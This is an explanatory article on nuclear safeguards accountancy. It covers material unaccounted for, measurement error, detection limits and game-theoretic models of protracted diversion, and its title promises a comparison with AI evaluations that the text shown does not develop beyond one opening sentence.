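# Material unaccounted for: the statistical limits on detecting nuclear diversion, and whether AI evaluations have similar limits

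## How a material balance is closed

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the amount of nuclear material a plant should hold according to its records and the amount its staff measure. Plants that process uranium or plutonium calculate MUF at regular intervals, often once a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world, uses it to check that no government has taken material from one to make weapons. Because no measurement is perfect, MUF in many plants differs from zero even when nothing is missing, and a small enough loss can pass unnoticed. How small the loss must be is a statistical question. People who test AI systems for rare misbehaviour face a related question, since they too must judge from limited data whether it is happening.

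### From a treaty to a set of books

The duty not to divert material comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Every party except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). The treaty also protects the right to use nuclear energy peacefully, so a party may lawfully own a plant that separates plutonium. A breach would therefore depend on what the government does with the plutonium rather than on possession, and inspectors cannot measure what it plans to do.

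Inspectors can keep track of the material. Each of these states accepts IAEA inspections and related checks, together called safeguards, under an agreement with the agency. The template for the agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Its paragraph 28 gives the aim as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to weapons "or for purposes unknown", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Including unknown purposes makes the inspectors' job much easier, because they only have to show that missing plutonium has left peaceful use, not that it went into a bomb.

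Given that aim, the work is close to an audit. The state keeps the books, and the IAEA checks them with its own measurements. An IAEA booklet calls the agency an "objective international auditor". Paragraph 29 of INFCIRC/153 makes material accountancy the safeguards measure of fundamental importance, complemented by containment (walls, sealed containers) and surveillance (such as cameras). Under paragraph 30, the inspectors' technical conclusion is a statement of the MUF for each accounting area over a specific period, with its limits of accuracy. So the drafters accepted from the start that the result would include some error.

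The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) also compares the practice to financial accounting, though it warns of vast differences between the two. One obvious difference is that plutonium dissolved in acid can't be counted exactly, the way money in a till can, so the amount has to be estimated from measurements.

The IAEA no longer relies on accountancy alone. In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states, it began to look at each state's nuclear programme as a whole. But the IAEA (2014) told its Board of Governors that accountancy and its verification in the field would "remain at the core of safeguards implementation".

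### One balance, step by step

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, describes the basic principle as keeping records of how much nuclear material should be on site and comparing them with a measured inventory.

The first step is to draw the boundary of a material balance area, which is part or sometimes all of a plant. Staff must be able to determine the quantity of material in every transfer across the boundary and, when necessary, the quantity inside. INFCIRC/153 ties the size of the area to the accuracy of the balance. It also recommends using walls and seals to help ensure that every flow is measured. A state may ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process step, presumably so that inspectors can check what goes in and comes out without studying the step itself.

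Within the area, the IAEA selects key measurement points, which are places such as the entrance, exit, waste outlet and stores where the material is in a form that staff can measure. At each point, the operator records material in batches. For a can of plutonium oxide powder, staff weigh the contents and send a small sample to a laboratory, which measures the fraction that is plutonium. For a tank of solution, they multiply its volume by its plutonium concentration. The operator records both results in grams of plutonium.

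The ledger covers one material balance period, the time between two physical inventories. The operator starts with the amount measured at the last inventory, adds receipts, and subtracts shipments, measured waste and losses from radioactive decay. Decay matters because plutonium-241 has a half-life of only about 14 years. The running total is the book inventory. The state reports each change to the inventory to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred.

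At the end of the period, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring or estimating every batch on hand and adding up the results. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, staff usually prepare by running the process down and cleaning out the equipment, so that as much material as possible is in containers they can measure. *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory training manual (Pillay, 1989), recommends timing the balance to fit the plant's operations, because the hardest material to measure may then be absent.

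IAEA inspectors arrive at the same time or soon after. They work from the operator's itemised list, compare it with the ledger and with the state's reports, and then check a random sample of the items. The IAEA glossary gives the basic formula for the size of the sample:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the smallest number of items a diverter would have to empty to obtain the amount of concern, and β is the chance that inspectors miss all of them. If inspectors check n of the N items, they miss any given emptied item with probability 1 − n/N, and they miss all D with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

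Suppose a store holds 60 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, and the amount of concern is 8 kg. A diverter must empty four cans. Inspectors must check 27 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the emptied cans, 10 for a 50% chance, and 4 for a 20% chance. The IAEA calls these three detection probabilities high, medium and low.

The calculation assumes that the diverter emptied whole cans and that the instrument can detect an empty one. Someone could also get 8 kg by taking 133 grams from each of the 60 cans. Every can in the sample would then be short by only about 7%, and a quick check that a can contains plutonium would not detect the loss. Pillay explains that inspectors need more precise measurements to find many small removals than to find a few large ones.

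With the inventory done, the operator can close the balance. The formula, as the Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives it for American users, is:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory. In American domestic practice, the result is often called the inventory difference.

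The example below is a material balance for a hypothetical plant that makes plutonium fuel. Its lines follow the order that INFCIRC/153 prescribes for a material balance report.

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 120.0 |
| Receipts, as stated by the shipper | +400.0 |
| Shipments of finished fuel | −385.0 |
| Measured waste | −2.0 |
| Ending book inventory | 133.0 |
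| Shipper/receiver difference | −0.4 |
| Adjusted ending book inventory | 132.6 |
| Ending physical inventory | 131.4 |
| Material unaccounted for | 1.2 |

The supplier declared 400.0 kg and the plant measured 399.6 kg on arrival, a shipper/receiver difference of 0.4 kg. With the plant's figure for X, the formula gives a MUF of (120.0 + 399.6 − 387.0) − 131.4 = 1.2 kg. A positive MUF is an apparent loss and a negative MUF is an apparent gain. The loss is called apparent because the balance alone is not enough to establish whether 1.2 kg of plutonium is actually missing.

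The next period opens with the measured 131.4 kg, not the 132.6 kg in the books, so the missing 1.2 kg drops out of the ledger. If that material was in a pipe all along and workers recover it a few months later, the next balance will tend to show a gain of about the same size. An error in measuring the inventory has a similar effect, because the same figure closes one period and opens the next. A figure that is too low raises the first MUF and lowers the second.

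### Why the balance is seldom zero

In an item facility, the material stays in separate, identifiable units that nobody opens or alters, such as fuel assemblies. Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities. Accounting there mainly means counting the units, reading their serial numbers and checking their seals. MUF should be exactly zero. Any other value means that something is wrong, perhaps only a bookkeeping mistake, and needs investigation.

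A bulk-handling facility processes material as liquid, gas or powder, or in large numbers of small pieces such as pellets. Examples include conversion, enrichment and fuel fabrication plants, as well as reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. Their operators expect a nonzero MUF. *MUF and SigmaMUF*, Sandia National Laboratories' documentation for a program that analyses material balances, explains that a normally running plant would balance to zero with perfect measurements, but measurement error ensures that it never does.

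Measurement error is only one possible cause of the 1.2 kg difference in the invented plant. A scale may read slightly high when material arrives, or slightly low when it leaves. A clerk may have failed to enter a shipment, which leaves the book inventory too high. Some plutonium may have gone out in unmeasured waste, or stuck to the insides of pipes, filters and gloveboxes (the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it). A tank may have leaked, or someone may have stolen plutonium.

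However, only unnoticed leaks and thefts appear in MUF. INFCIRC/153 lists accidental loss and theft among the ordinary decreases in inventory, under "other loss". Once an operator knows of a theft and records the amount, that amount is included in Y and no longer contributes to MUF.

The causes can also cancel, because some raise the MUF and others lower it. In the invented plant, a thief could have taken 3 kg while errors lowered the MUF by 1.8 kg, and the report would still show 1.2 kg. Whether it is large or near zero, the MUF is therefore weaker evidence for or against theft than it looks.

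Analysts compare a MUF with σMUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would produce. The IAEA glossary excludes mistakes such as copying errors from this figure. A MUF much larger than σMUF suggests that measurement error does not fully explain it, but does not show which other cause contributed.

### How much, how soon and how surely

Paragraph 28 refers to "significant" quantities and "timely" detection, and the IAEA has had to define both terms numerically. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from critical masses. The invented plant receives 50 significant quantities of plutonium in one period, so diverting only 2% of that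 flow would yield one.

Timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should be able to detect a diversion, are based on the time a state would need to turn the diverted material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as the oxide, and one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the factories and tested the rest of the device. Closing a balance once a year is too slow to detect a diversion within these times, so inspectors also make checks between the annual inventories.

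Those interim checks are better suited to abrupt diversion than to protracted diversion. Abrupt diversion is the removal of a significant quantity in a single action, while protracted diversion is the removal of small amounts that eventually add up to one. Under the IAEA's definition, the small amounts add up within a single balance period. Sandia National Laboratories also uses "protracted" for losses spread over several periods or several areas, and this wider sense covers a diverter who takes a little every year. An inspector can notice four missing cans on a visit but not the loss of a few grams a day from a process line, for which the evidence lies mostly in the material balance.

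Deciding whether a given MUF is evidence of a loss requires a rule, and any rule can fail in two ways. It may signal a loss when there is none, with a probability α called the false alarm probability. It may also miss a real loss, with probability β, so the detection probability is 1 − β. Pillay describes a common rule, which is to investigate any balance outside the limits around zero that would contain 95% of all balances if nothing were missing. Its false alarm probability is 5%. The IAEA glossary gives 1% as a typical value, since each alarm means an investigation. Even at 1%, an agency that closed 100 balances a year at plants where nothing was missing could expect about one false alarm a year.

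A detection probability is meaningful only for a stated size of loss. The same test might be almost certain to detect a loss of 30 kg but unlikely to detect a loss of 2 kg. The period over which the loss occurs also matters, because a test applied to one balance at a time works well for a single large removal but poorly for a series of small ones.

A lower alarm threshold misses fewer real losses but causes more false alarms. If the invented plant raised an alarm at 1 kg, its MUF of 1.2 kg would trigger an investigation, and so would many harmless balances in other years. An alarm set at 3 kg would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real losses. For a loss of a given size in a single balance, reducing both kinds of error requires a smaller σMUF.

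## Measurement error and the smallest loss one balance can reveal

The smallest σMUF a plant can achieve depends on how well its staff can measure plutonium and on what kind of error they make. Random error changes from one measurement to the next, so it tends to cancel over many measurements, while systematic error stays the same and builds up. Staff at a large plant measure plutonium hundreds of times a year, so systematic error largely determines how big a loss must be before a single balance is likely to reveal it.

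### One tank of plutonium solution

Workers at a reprocessing plant dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and collect the solution in a tank. Suppose one batch is 10,000 litres with 2.5 grams of plutonium per litre, or 25 kg in all. Staff calculate the volume from the pressure, density and temperature of the liquid, using an equation that engineers fitted when they calibrated the tank. To find the concentration, they take a sample, add a known amount of one plutonium isotope (a "spike") and measure the ratio of isotopes in the mixture.

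Some errors differ from batch to batch. For example, the solution may be slightly uneven or the pressure reading may fluctuate. Other errors repeat. If the calibration equation gives volumes that are 0.1% too high, it adds 25 grams to the measured amount in this batch and in every later batch of the same size. If the spike contains 0.2% less plutonium than its certificate states, every measured concentration is 0.2% too high. Sampling can also make concentrations consistently too high, because plants often use air to lift the liquid out of the tank, and evaporation on the way concentrates the sample.

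The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the standard deviations that a typical plant laboratory should be able to achieve. For this tank, in a new and large plant, they are:

| Step | Random error (%) | Systematic error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the volume | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Taking the sample | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Measuring the concentration | 0.20 | 0.20 |
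| Combined | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The last row follows from two rules. When staff multiply a volume by a concentration, small percentage errors in the two add. When errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add, so the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares. It is smaller than the sum of the standard deviations because independent errors partly cancel.

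For one batch, then, the random error has a standard deviation of about 91 grams and the systematic error 75 grams. They are about the same size. Over a year they are not. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the variance of a sum of n measurements as

n²σS² + nσR²

where σS is the standard deviation of the systematic error in one measurement and σR that of the random error. If the plant processes 300 such batches a year, 7,500 kg of plutonium in all, the random errors combine to 91 grams × √300, or 1.6 kg. The systematic errors all point the same way and combine to 75 grams × 300, or 22.5 kg.

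Measuring the same batch repeatedly does not help much either. The average of n measurements has a variance of σS² + σR²/n. With 100 complete measurements of the tank, the random error would fall from 91 grams to 9, while the systematic error would stay at 75. Sandia National Laboratories advises users of its balance program that repeated measurement reduces the error terms by about 1/n, but this is true only of the variance of the random error.

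To reduce systematic error, staff have to measure reference materials of known plutonium content and correct for the difference. Some error always remains, if only because nobody knows the content of the reference material exactly. Recalibration can also turn long-term systematic error, which the IAEA glossary defines as lasting for the whole period under analysis, into short-term systematic error, which lasts for only part of it. If staff recalibrated everything each month, and the new errors were independent of the old ones, the 22.5 kg would shrink by a factor of √12 to 6.5 kg. That is probably optimistic, since successive calibrations often rely on the same reference materials.

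### Adding up the errors in a balance

All four terms in the balance formula, MUF = PB + X − Y − PE, contain errors: the opening inventory, the increases, the decreases and the closing inventory. If the errors were unrelated, their variances would add, whatever the signs in front of the terms:

σMUF² = σPB² + σX² + σY² + σPE²

However, staff often measure the opening and closing inventories (PB and PE) with the same instruments, so the two share a systematic error. If a scale reads 0.2% high both times, it overstates both inventories, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of the error. The formula needs a covariance term to account for this.

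To derive it, write each measured inventory as the true amount times (1 + S + R). S is the relative systematic error, with standard deviation δS, and is the same both times. R is the relative random error, with standard deviation δR, and takes a new value each time. The error in PB − PE is then

PB·R₁ − PE·R₂ + (PB − PE)·S

and its variance is

(PB² + PE²)·δR² + (PB − PE)²·δS²

Multiplying out the second bracket gives PB²δS² + PE²δS² − 2·PB·PE·δS². The final piece is the covariance term, and its minus sign means that the shared error makes σMUF smaller. If the two inventories are equal, the systematic error drops out completely. The variance of the whole balance is

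σMUF² = σX² + σY² + (PB² + PE²)·δR² + (PB − PE)²·δS²

Sandia's version of the derivation assumes that nobody recalibrates the instruments between the two inventories. Recalibration helps to average out errors in the flows, but it also stops the errors in the two inventories from cancelling.

The invented fuel plant had a MUF of 1.2 kg. To apply the formula to it, suppose each total has a relative error of 0.1% random and 0.2% systematic, except waste, which has a relative error of 10% overall.

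| Source of error | Standard deviation (kg) |
|---|---|
| Receipts, 399.6 kg | 0.89 |
| Shipments, 385.0 kg | 0.86 |
| Waste, 2.0 kg | 0.20 |
| Inventories of 120.0 and 131.4 kg, random error | 0.18 |
| Inventories, systematic error | 0.02 |
| σMUF | 1.27 |

If the systematic errors in the two inventories were unrelated, the 0.02 kg would be 0.36 kg. The MUF of 1.2 kg is slightly less than one σMUF, so measurement error alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about one year in three.

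Here the receipts and shipments account for most of σMUF. The inventory matters more in a plant that holds a lot of material and moves little of it. Bonner and colleagues model a plant that takes in 4 kg a month and holds 40 kg, with random and systematic errors of 1% each. Their figures imply a σMUF of 0.57 kg for a monthly balance, with 98% of the variance coming from random error in the two inventories. If the same plant held only 4 kg, σMUF would be 0.10 kg. This is another reason to run down the process before an inventory.

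### What the IAEA expects plants to achieve

In the 1970s, the IAEA used operating experience to set an expected relative uncertainty for a balance at each type of plant. The symbol is δE, and the IAEA glossary still lists the values:

| Type of plant | δE | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.005 | 0.5% |
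| Uranium reprocessing | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 0.010 | 1% |
| Separate scrap store | 0.04 | 4% |
| Separate waste store | 0.25 | 25% |

Multiplying δE by a plant's throughput for the period gives a rough value for σMUF. Much of the spread in the table probably comes from how evenly the material is mixed. A small sample from a drum of dirty scrap, for example, may differ a lot from the rest of the drum. The target values for random sampling error are 0.05% for the uranium hexafluoride that enrichment plants handle, 0.3% for dissolved used fuel, 1% for clean scrap from mixed uranium-plutonium fuel and 10% for dirty scrap.

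The IAEA acknowledges that the δE values reflect what plants could achieve several decades ago and that it has never revised them, though it still considers them usable as overall limits. The values apply only to a whole balance, so they can't be used to judge how well a particular laboratory measures plutonium concentration.

The International Target Values give a random and a systematic component of measurement error for each combination of method and material. European safeguards specialists drew up the first list of this kind in 1979, and the IAEA has published its own since 1993. In the current edition, both components are 0.15% for plutonium in oxide or nitrate measured by titration. For plutonium in dissolved used fuel measured with an X-ray instrument, the random component is 0.8% and the systematic component is 0.5%. For dilute waste solutions measured by counting alpha particles,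 both are 7%. The values are goals for ordinary working conditions, not legal requirements or the best results laboratories have achieved.

Most of the values come from a database in which the IAEA has paired operators' figures with its own inspectors' measurements for more than 30 years. Bonner and colleagues describe the basic statistical method, which estimates the operator's and the inspector's random errors separately without either measuring an item twice. Suppose an operator and an inspector each measure the same ten cans. The cans differ in their true contents, so the two sets of results rise and fall together, and the covariance between them estimates how much the true contents vary. Subtracting that covariance from the variance of either set of results leaves the variance due to random error in that set.

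Repeated visits by inspectors can reveal systematic error. If their results are high as a group on one visit and low as a group on the next, by more than random error can explain, something must have changed between visits and stayed constant during each one. IAEA analysts calculate initial values this way, and outside experts then review them. Because the method uses actual differences, it includes sources of error that nobody has identified, but it assumes that the operator reports its figures honestly.

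### The alarm threshold and the detection limit

A single balance combines many measurements, so its total error should be close to normally distributed, as Bonner and colleagues point out. If nothing is missing, the MUF is centred on zero with standard deviation σMUF. Removing an amount L shifts the centre to L and leaves the spread about the same.

A diverter makes the MUF larger, so a test for diversion can be one-sided and ignore apparent gains. A normal variable exceeds its average by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. To keep the false alarm probability at 5%, the inspectors therefore set

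alarm threshold = 1.645 σMUF

A loss equal to the threshold would raise the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the MUF as to raise it. More generally,

detection probability = Φ(L/σMUF − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. For a detection probability of 95%, the value in brackets must be 1.645, and so

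detection limit = 1.645 σMUF + 1.645 σMUF = 3.29 σMUF

The IAEA once used the same formula, with σMUF written as δE times throughput, to define what it called a plant's expected accountancy capability.

The factor of 3.29 depends on the two error rates. With a 1% false alarm rate, the limit rises to 3.97 σMUF. The IAEA glossary mentions alarm limits of two or three σMUF, and with the alarm set at three, a loss would have to reach 4.65 σMUF for 95% detection. So 3.29 is somewhat low for an inspectorate that wants few false alarms.

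The results for three plants show how much the limit depends on throughput. The last column gives the chance of an alarm if 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity, is missing.

| Plutonium per year | Relative error | σMUF | Alarm threshold | Detection limit | Alarm if 8 kg is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 0.5% | 1 kg | 1.6 kg | 3.3 kg | over 99.9% |
| 800 kg | 0.5% | 4 kg | 6.6 kg | 13 kg | 64% |
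| 7,500 kg | 1% | 75 kg | 123 kg | about 246 kg | 6% |

At the smallest plant, a loss of 8 kg is eight times σMUF, so the test would almost certainly detect it if the staff have estimated their errors correctly. Bonner and colleagues cite the 800 kg plant as an example of a plant that would not reliably detect the loss of a significant quantity over a year. At the largest plant, the test is nearly useless against an 8 kg loss. The alarm would sound 5% of the time with nothing missing and 6.2% of the time with 8 kg missing. Even with 40 kg missing, which is five significant quantities, it would sound only 13% of the time.

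Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology first calculated the 246 kg figure in 1990, for the reprocessing plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Miller used the IAEA's 1% and assumed one physical inventory a year. With those assumptions, a throughput of about 7,500 kg gives his result, or more than 30 significant quantities.

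Inspectors would investigate any MUF above 123 kg. A real loss of 246 kg would trigger an investigation 95% of the time, and smaller losses would sometimes trigger one too. Lyman explains the 246 kg as the amount that a diversion would have to exceed before one could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened. That isn't quite right, because an alarm doesn't make diversion 95% certain. How likely diversion is after an alarm also depends on how likely it was beforehand and on how often innocent causes produce a large MUF.

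A more serious objection is that the 1% figure dates from the 1970s. With the 2022 target values, the systematic error on 7,500 kg of dissolved fuel was 22.5 kg. If the plant ships its plutonium as oxide and measures it by weighing and titration, the target values imply a further error of about 11 kg. Combined with the small random error on the input, these give a σMUF of about 25 kg and a detection limit of about 83 kg. This rough estimate leaves out waste, hold-up and the inventories, and treats every systematic error as lasting all year. Measurement has apparently improved a great deal, but the limit is still about ten significant quantities, and an 8 kg loss would raise the alarm only 9% of the time.

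For the limit to equal 8 kg, σMUF must be 8/3.29, or 2.43 kg. With a relative error of 1%, σMUF reaches that value at a throughput of 243 kg per balance period, and with 0.5%, at 486 kg. To reach the 8 kg limit with one balance a year, a plant that handles 7,500 kg would need a relative error of 0.03%, which is a third of the target for systematic error in the tank volume alone.

The plant could instead close a balance about every 12 days, which would keep the throughput in each period below 243 kg. But shortening the period would not reduce the random error in the inventories, and a diverter could spread the loss over several periods. People also disagree about whether such a high annual limit matters, given the other safeguards at such a plant.

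Uranium plants have the same problem at a larger scale. The significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is as high as 75 kg of uranium-235 because a state would have to enrich the material further before it could make a weapon. With a measurement error of 0.3%, a fuel plant's detection limit reaches 75 kg when it processes about 7,600 kg of uranium-235 per balance period, or about 190 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4%.

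### When σMUF itself is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the inspectors know σMUF. In practice they estimate it, and the estimate may be poor. Suppose they believe that σMUF at the 7,500 kg plant is 75 kg and set the alarm at 123 kg, but the true value is different:

| True σMUF | False alarm probability | Chance of detecting a 246 kg loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg | 0.7% | 99% |
| 75 kg | 5% | 95% |
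| 100 kg | 11% | 89% |

If the true σMUF is 100 kg, the inspectors will have twice as many false alarms as they planned for and will also miss more large losses. If it is 50 kg, as in the first row of the table, they could have set the alarm at 82 kg and detected a loss of 164 kg 95% of the time. With the alarm at 123 kg, they detect it only 79% of the time. An operator who wanted to hide a loss would therefore benefit from exaggerating the plant's measurement errors, which is one reason for the IAEA to make its own estimates.

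Those estimates are uncertain, especially for systematic error. Bonner and colleagues simulated five inspections with ten paired measurements in each. The estimated standard deviation of the operator's random error was typically off by 8% to 37%, depending on the shape of the error distribution. The estimate for systematic error was typically off by about 50%. Systematic error is harder to estimate because it stays constant during each inspection, so five inspections provide only five examples of it, compared with 50 examples of random error.

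Uncertainty about the measurement errors also makes the probability of detecting a loss uncertain. In one simulation, a plant closed 12 monthly balances and lost material in four of them. When the errors were known exactly, a test of each month's MUF on its own detected the loss 15% of the time, and a test of the running total detected it 50% of the time. When the random error was uncertain by 30% and the systematic error by 50%, the detection probability ranged from 9% to 41% for the monthly test and from 11% to 92% for the running total. For some other tests that combine evidence from several months, it stayed at 96% or more.

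Laboratories and inspectors have also disagreed about how to express measurement error. Most laboratories follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, the general reference in measurement science. Under the GUM, a laboratory writes down the equation for its result, estimates the uncertainty of each input, and combines these into a single uncertainty for the result. At an IAEA meeting on the target values in 2010, some participants asked why the agency split the uncertainty into random and systematic parts when the GUM did not require it.

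In the tank example, suppose a laboratory reports that its plutonium concentrations have an uncertainty of 0.28%. If all of this is random, the error in the total for 300 batches is 1.2 kg. If all of it is systematic, the error is 21 kg. A customer who needs one result may not care whether the uncertainty is random or systematic, but anyone calculating σMUF has to know.

The participants agreed to keep the two components in the tables and add a column for the total uncertainty. Specialists from both sides then spent years comparing their methods and finished a joint paper in 2020. According to the IAEA, the specialists showed that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent and concluded that they suit different purposes.

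Using both also provides a check. A laboratory's GUM calculation covers only the sources of error that its staff have thought of, while the paired data from inspections reflect every source. If the observed error is larger than the calculated error, the calculation has left something out. Bonner and colleagues call the difference "dark uncertainty" and say it can be large for radiation measurements inside plants, where conditions vary and the items often differ from those used for calibration. An alarm threshold based only on the laboratory's calculation would then be too low, and more than 5% of balances with no diversion would set it off.

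## Slow diversion across many balances

When a plant closes its balance more often, each balance covers less material and has a smaller σMUF, so a single large removal becomes easier to detect. A diverter can respond by taking too little in each period for any one MUF to raise an alarm. Inspectors can look for this by adding up the MUFs, but the total is the same as the MUF from one annual balance.

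### Twelve monthly balances

Suppose a plant closes 12 monthly balances, each with standard deviation σ, and assume for now that their errors are independent. A diverter takes 0.95σ every month, or 11.4σ over the year.

The inspectors could add up the 12 values. Specialists call the running sum of MUF values CUMUF, for cumulative MUF. Its variance after 12 months is 12σ², so its standard deviation is √12 × σ, or 3.46σ. For a 5% false alarm probability the threshold is 1.645 × 3.46σ, or 5.7σ, and

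detection probability = Φ(11.4/3.46 − 1.645) = 95%

They could also test each month separately. If every monthly test had a 5% false alarm probability, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year would be 46%. To keep that chance at 5%, they must limit each test's false alarm probability to 1 − 0.95^(1/12), or 0.43%, which puts the threshold at 2.63σ. A monthly loss of 0.95σ then has a 4.6% chance of raising the alarm in any given month and a 43% chance of raising it at least once in 12 months.

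With the same measurements and the same false alarm probability, a single test on the year's total has a 95% chance of detecting the diversion, while the monthly tests together have a 43% chance. For the monthly tests to reach 95%, the diverter would have to take 1.86σ a month, or 22σ over the year, almost twice as much.

The monthly tests are better at detecting a loss that happens all at once. If 4.3σ disappears in a single month, they detect it about 95% of the time. The test on the sum detects it only 34% of the time, because the sum also includes the measurement errors of the 11 months in which nothing was missing.

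### Why consecutive balances are correlated

In a real plant, the errors in neighbouring months' MUFs are negatively correlated. January's closing inventory is also February's opening inventory, so an error in it moves the two MUFs in opposite directions.

Write I for a measured inventory and D for the measured net flow in a period (receipts minus shipments and waste). The sum of two balances is

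MUF₁ + MUF₂ = (I₀ + D₁ − I₁) + (I₁ + D₂ − I₂) = I₀ + D₁ + D₂ − I₂

The middle inventory cancels, along with any error in it. With 12 balances or 60, every inventory except the first and last cancels in the same way. CUMUF for a year therefore equals the MUF from a single annual balance.

Systematic errors in the flow measurements have the opposite effect. They create a positive correlation between MUFs, even for balances many months apart. A calibration error in January is probably still there in February, and it shifts both MUFs in the same direction.

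Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence*, worked out both effects for a model reprocessing plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes a balance every five working days, with a σMUF of 4.0 kg per balance. Their figures imply that the shared inventory alone would give neighbouring MUFs a correlation of −0.28. Calibration errors that never change add 0.41, for a net correlation of 0.13. MUFs further apart share no inventory, so their correlation is 0.41.

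These errors also build up at different rates. Over n periods, the error from the first and last inventories stays the same, the random error in the flows grows with √n, and the systematic error grows with n. A steady loss grows with n too, so waiting longer makes it stand out from the random error but not from the systematic error.

In the model plant, the standard deviation of CUMUF over 60 periods is 154 kg without recalibration. It would be 20.8 kg if staff recalibrated every instrument after each period and the new errors were independent of the old ones. With the 3.29 rule, the detection limits are about 508 kg and 68 kg. The larger limit averages 8.5 kg per five-day working week, which is more than one significant quantity. Doubling the run to 120 periods would barely change that weekly average.

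### What subdividing a balance cannot do

In *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, Avenhaus and Jaech (1981) considered whether inspectors could detect diversion better by using shorter balance periods or smaller areas. They assumed that the diverter spreads a given total in whatever way is hardest to detect, and they held the overall false alarm probability fixed. Under those assumptions, the best test uses only the total material unaccounted for over the whole period and area, and intermediate inventories don't raise the detection probability.

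According to Sandia National Laboratories, if the goal is to detect a loss within three months, one balance over three months is at least as good as three monthly ones. Weighting the monthly values does not help when nobody knows the pattern of the loss, and testing them separately before combining the results is worse.

The argument for smaller areas fails in the same way. If a plant splits one area into two, its staff have to measure everything that passes between the two areas. An error in that measurement raises the MUF of one area and lowers the MUF of the other by the same amount. The error cancels when inspectors add the two balances, but remains if they test each balance separately. A diverter can also take some material from each area.

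According to Sandia, Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors. Tom Burr and Michael Hamada of Los Alamos National Laboratory later included systematic errors, in work that includes *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013). Sandia reports that the conclusion did not change. The model plant would lead one to expect this, because the systematic error in its flows is the same whether staff close one balance or 60.

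The result applies only to protracted losses with an unknown pattern. Monthly tests did much better on abrupt losses in the example above. And if inspectors had reason to think that material left the plant only in March, they could give most of the weight to March's balance and ignore most of the error from the rest of the year.

The theorem also doesn't account for how quickly a loss is detected. A test on the annual total has the same detection probability whether the loss happened in January or December, but a January loss would go unreported for 11 months, far longer than the IAEA's timeliness goals allow. An inspectorate that accepts the theorem may still want frequent balances, because they can give an earlier warning and help investigators work out when and where the material went.

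### The diverter's best plan

Calling a diversion "hardest to detect" implies a contest, and Rudolf Avenhaus had been studying diversion with game theory since the 1970s. Avenhaus and Frick analysed how many inventory periods an inspectorate should use in an early paper, *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994) set out a fuller model in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*.

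Their game has an operator, who may divert, and an inspector, who may raise an alarm. In the simplest version the operator decides at the start whether to divert and how to divide the total among the periods. The inspector sees every MUF but decides only at the end. The operator needs a fixed critical amount, so taking less is worthless and taking more brings no extra benefit. The payoffs are as follows, with the inspector's first:

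| | No diversion | Diversion |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alarm | −e, −h | −a, −b |

The constants e, a, h and b are all positive. A missed diversion is the worst outcome for the inspector, so e and a are below 1. The operator loses from a false alarm (h), but less than from being caught (b).

Avenhaus and Zamir solve the game in two parts. They first fix the false alarm probability and let the two sides compete over the detection probability alone. One side's gain is then the other's loss. The operator's best plan is

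m = M × Σ1 / (1′Σ1)

Here M is the total to divert and m lists the amount to take in each period. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of the variance of each MUF and its covariance with every other. The symbol 1 is a column of ones and 1′ is a row of ones, so Σ1 adds up each row of the table and 1′Σ1 adds up the whole table. The amount taken in each period is therefore proportional to the covariance between that period's MUF and the sum of the MUFs over all periods.

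In the 12-month example, this means taking the same amount every month. If the months were independent but one had twice the σ of the others, the operator would take four times as much that month. In the 60-period model plant, the plan is almost even, with about 1% more taken in the first and last periods. So a diverter could come very close to the worst case without knowing the covariance matrix in detail.

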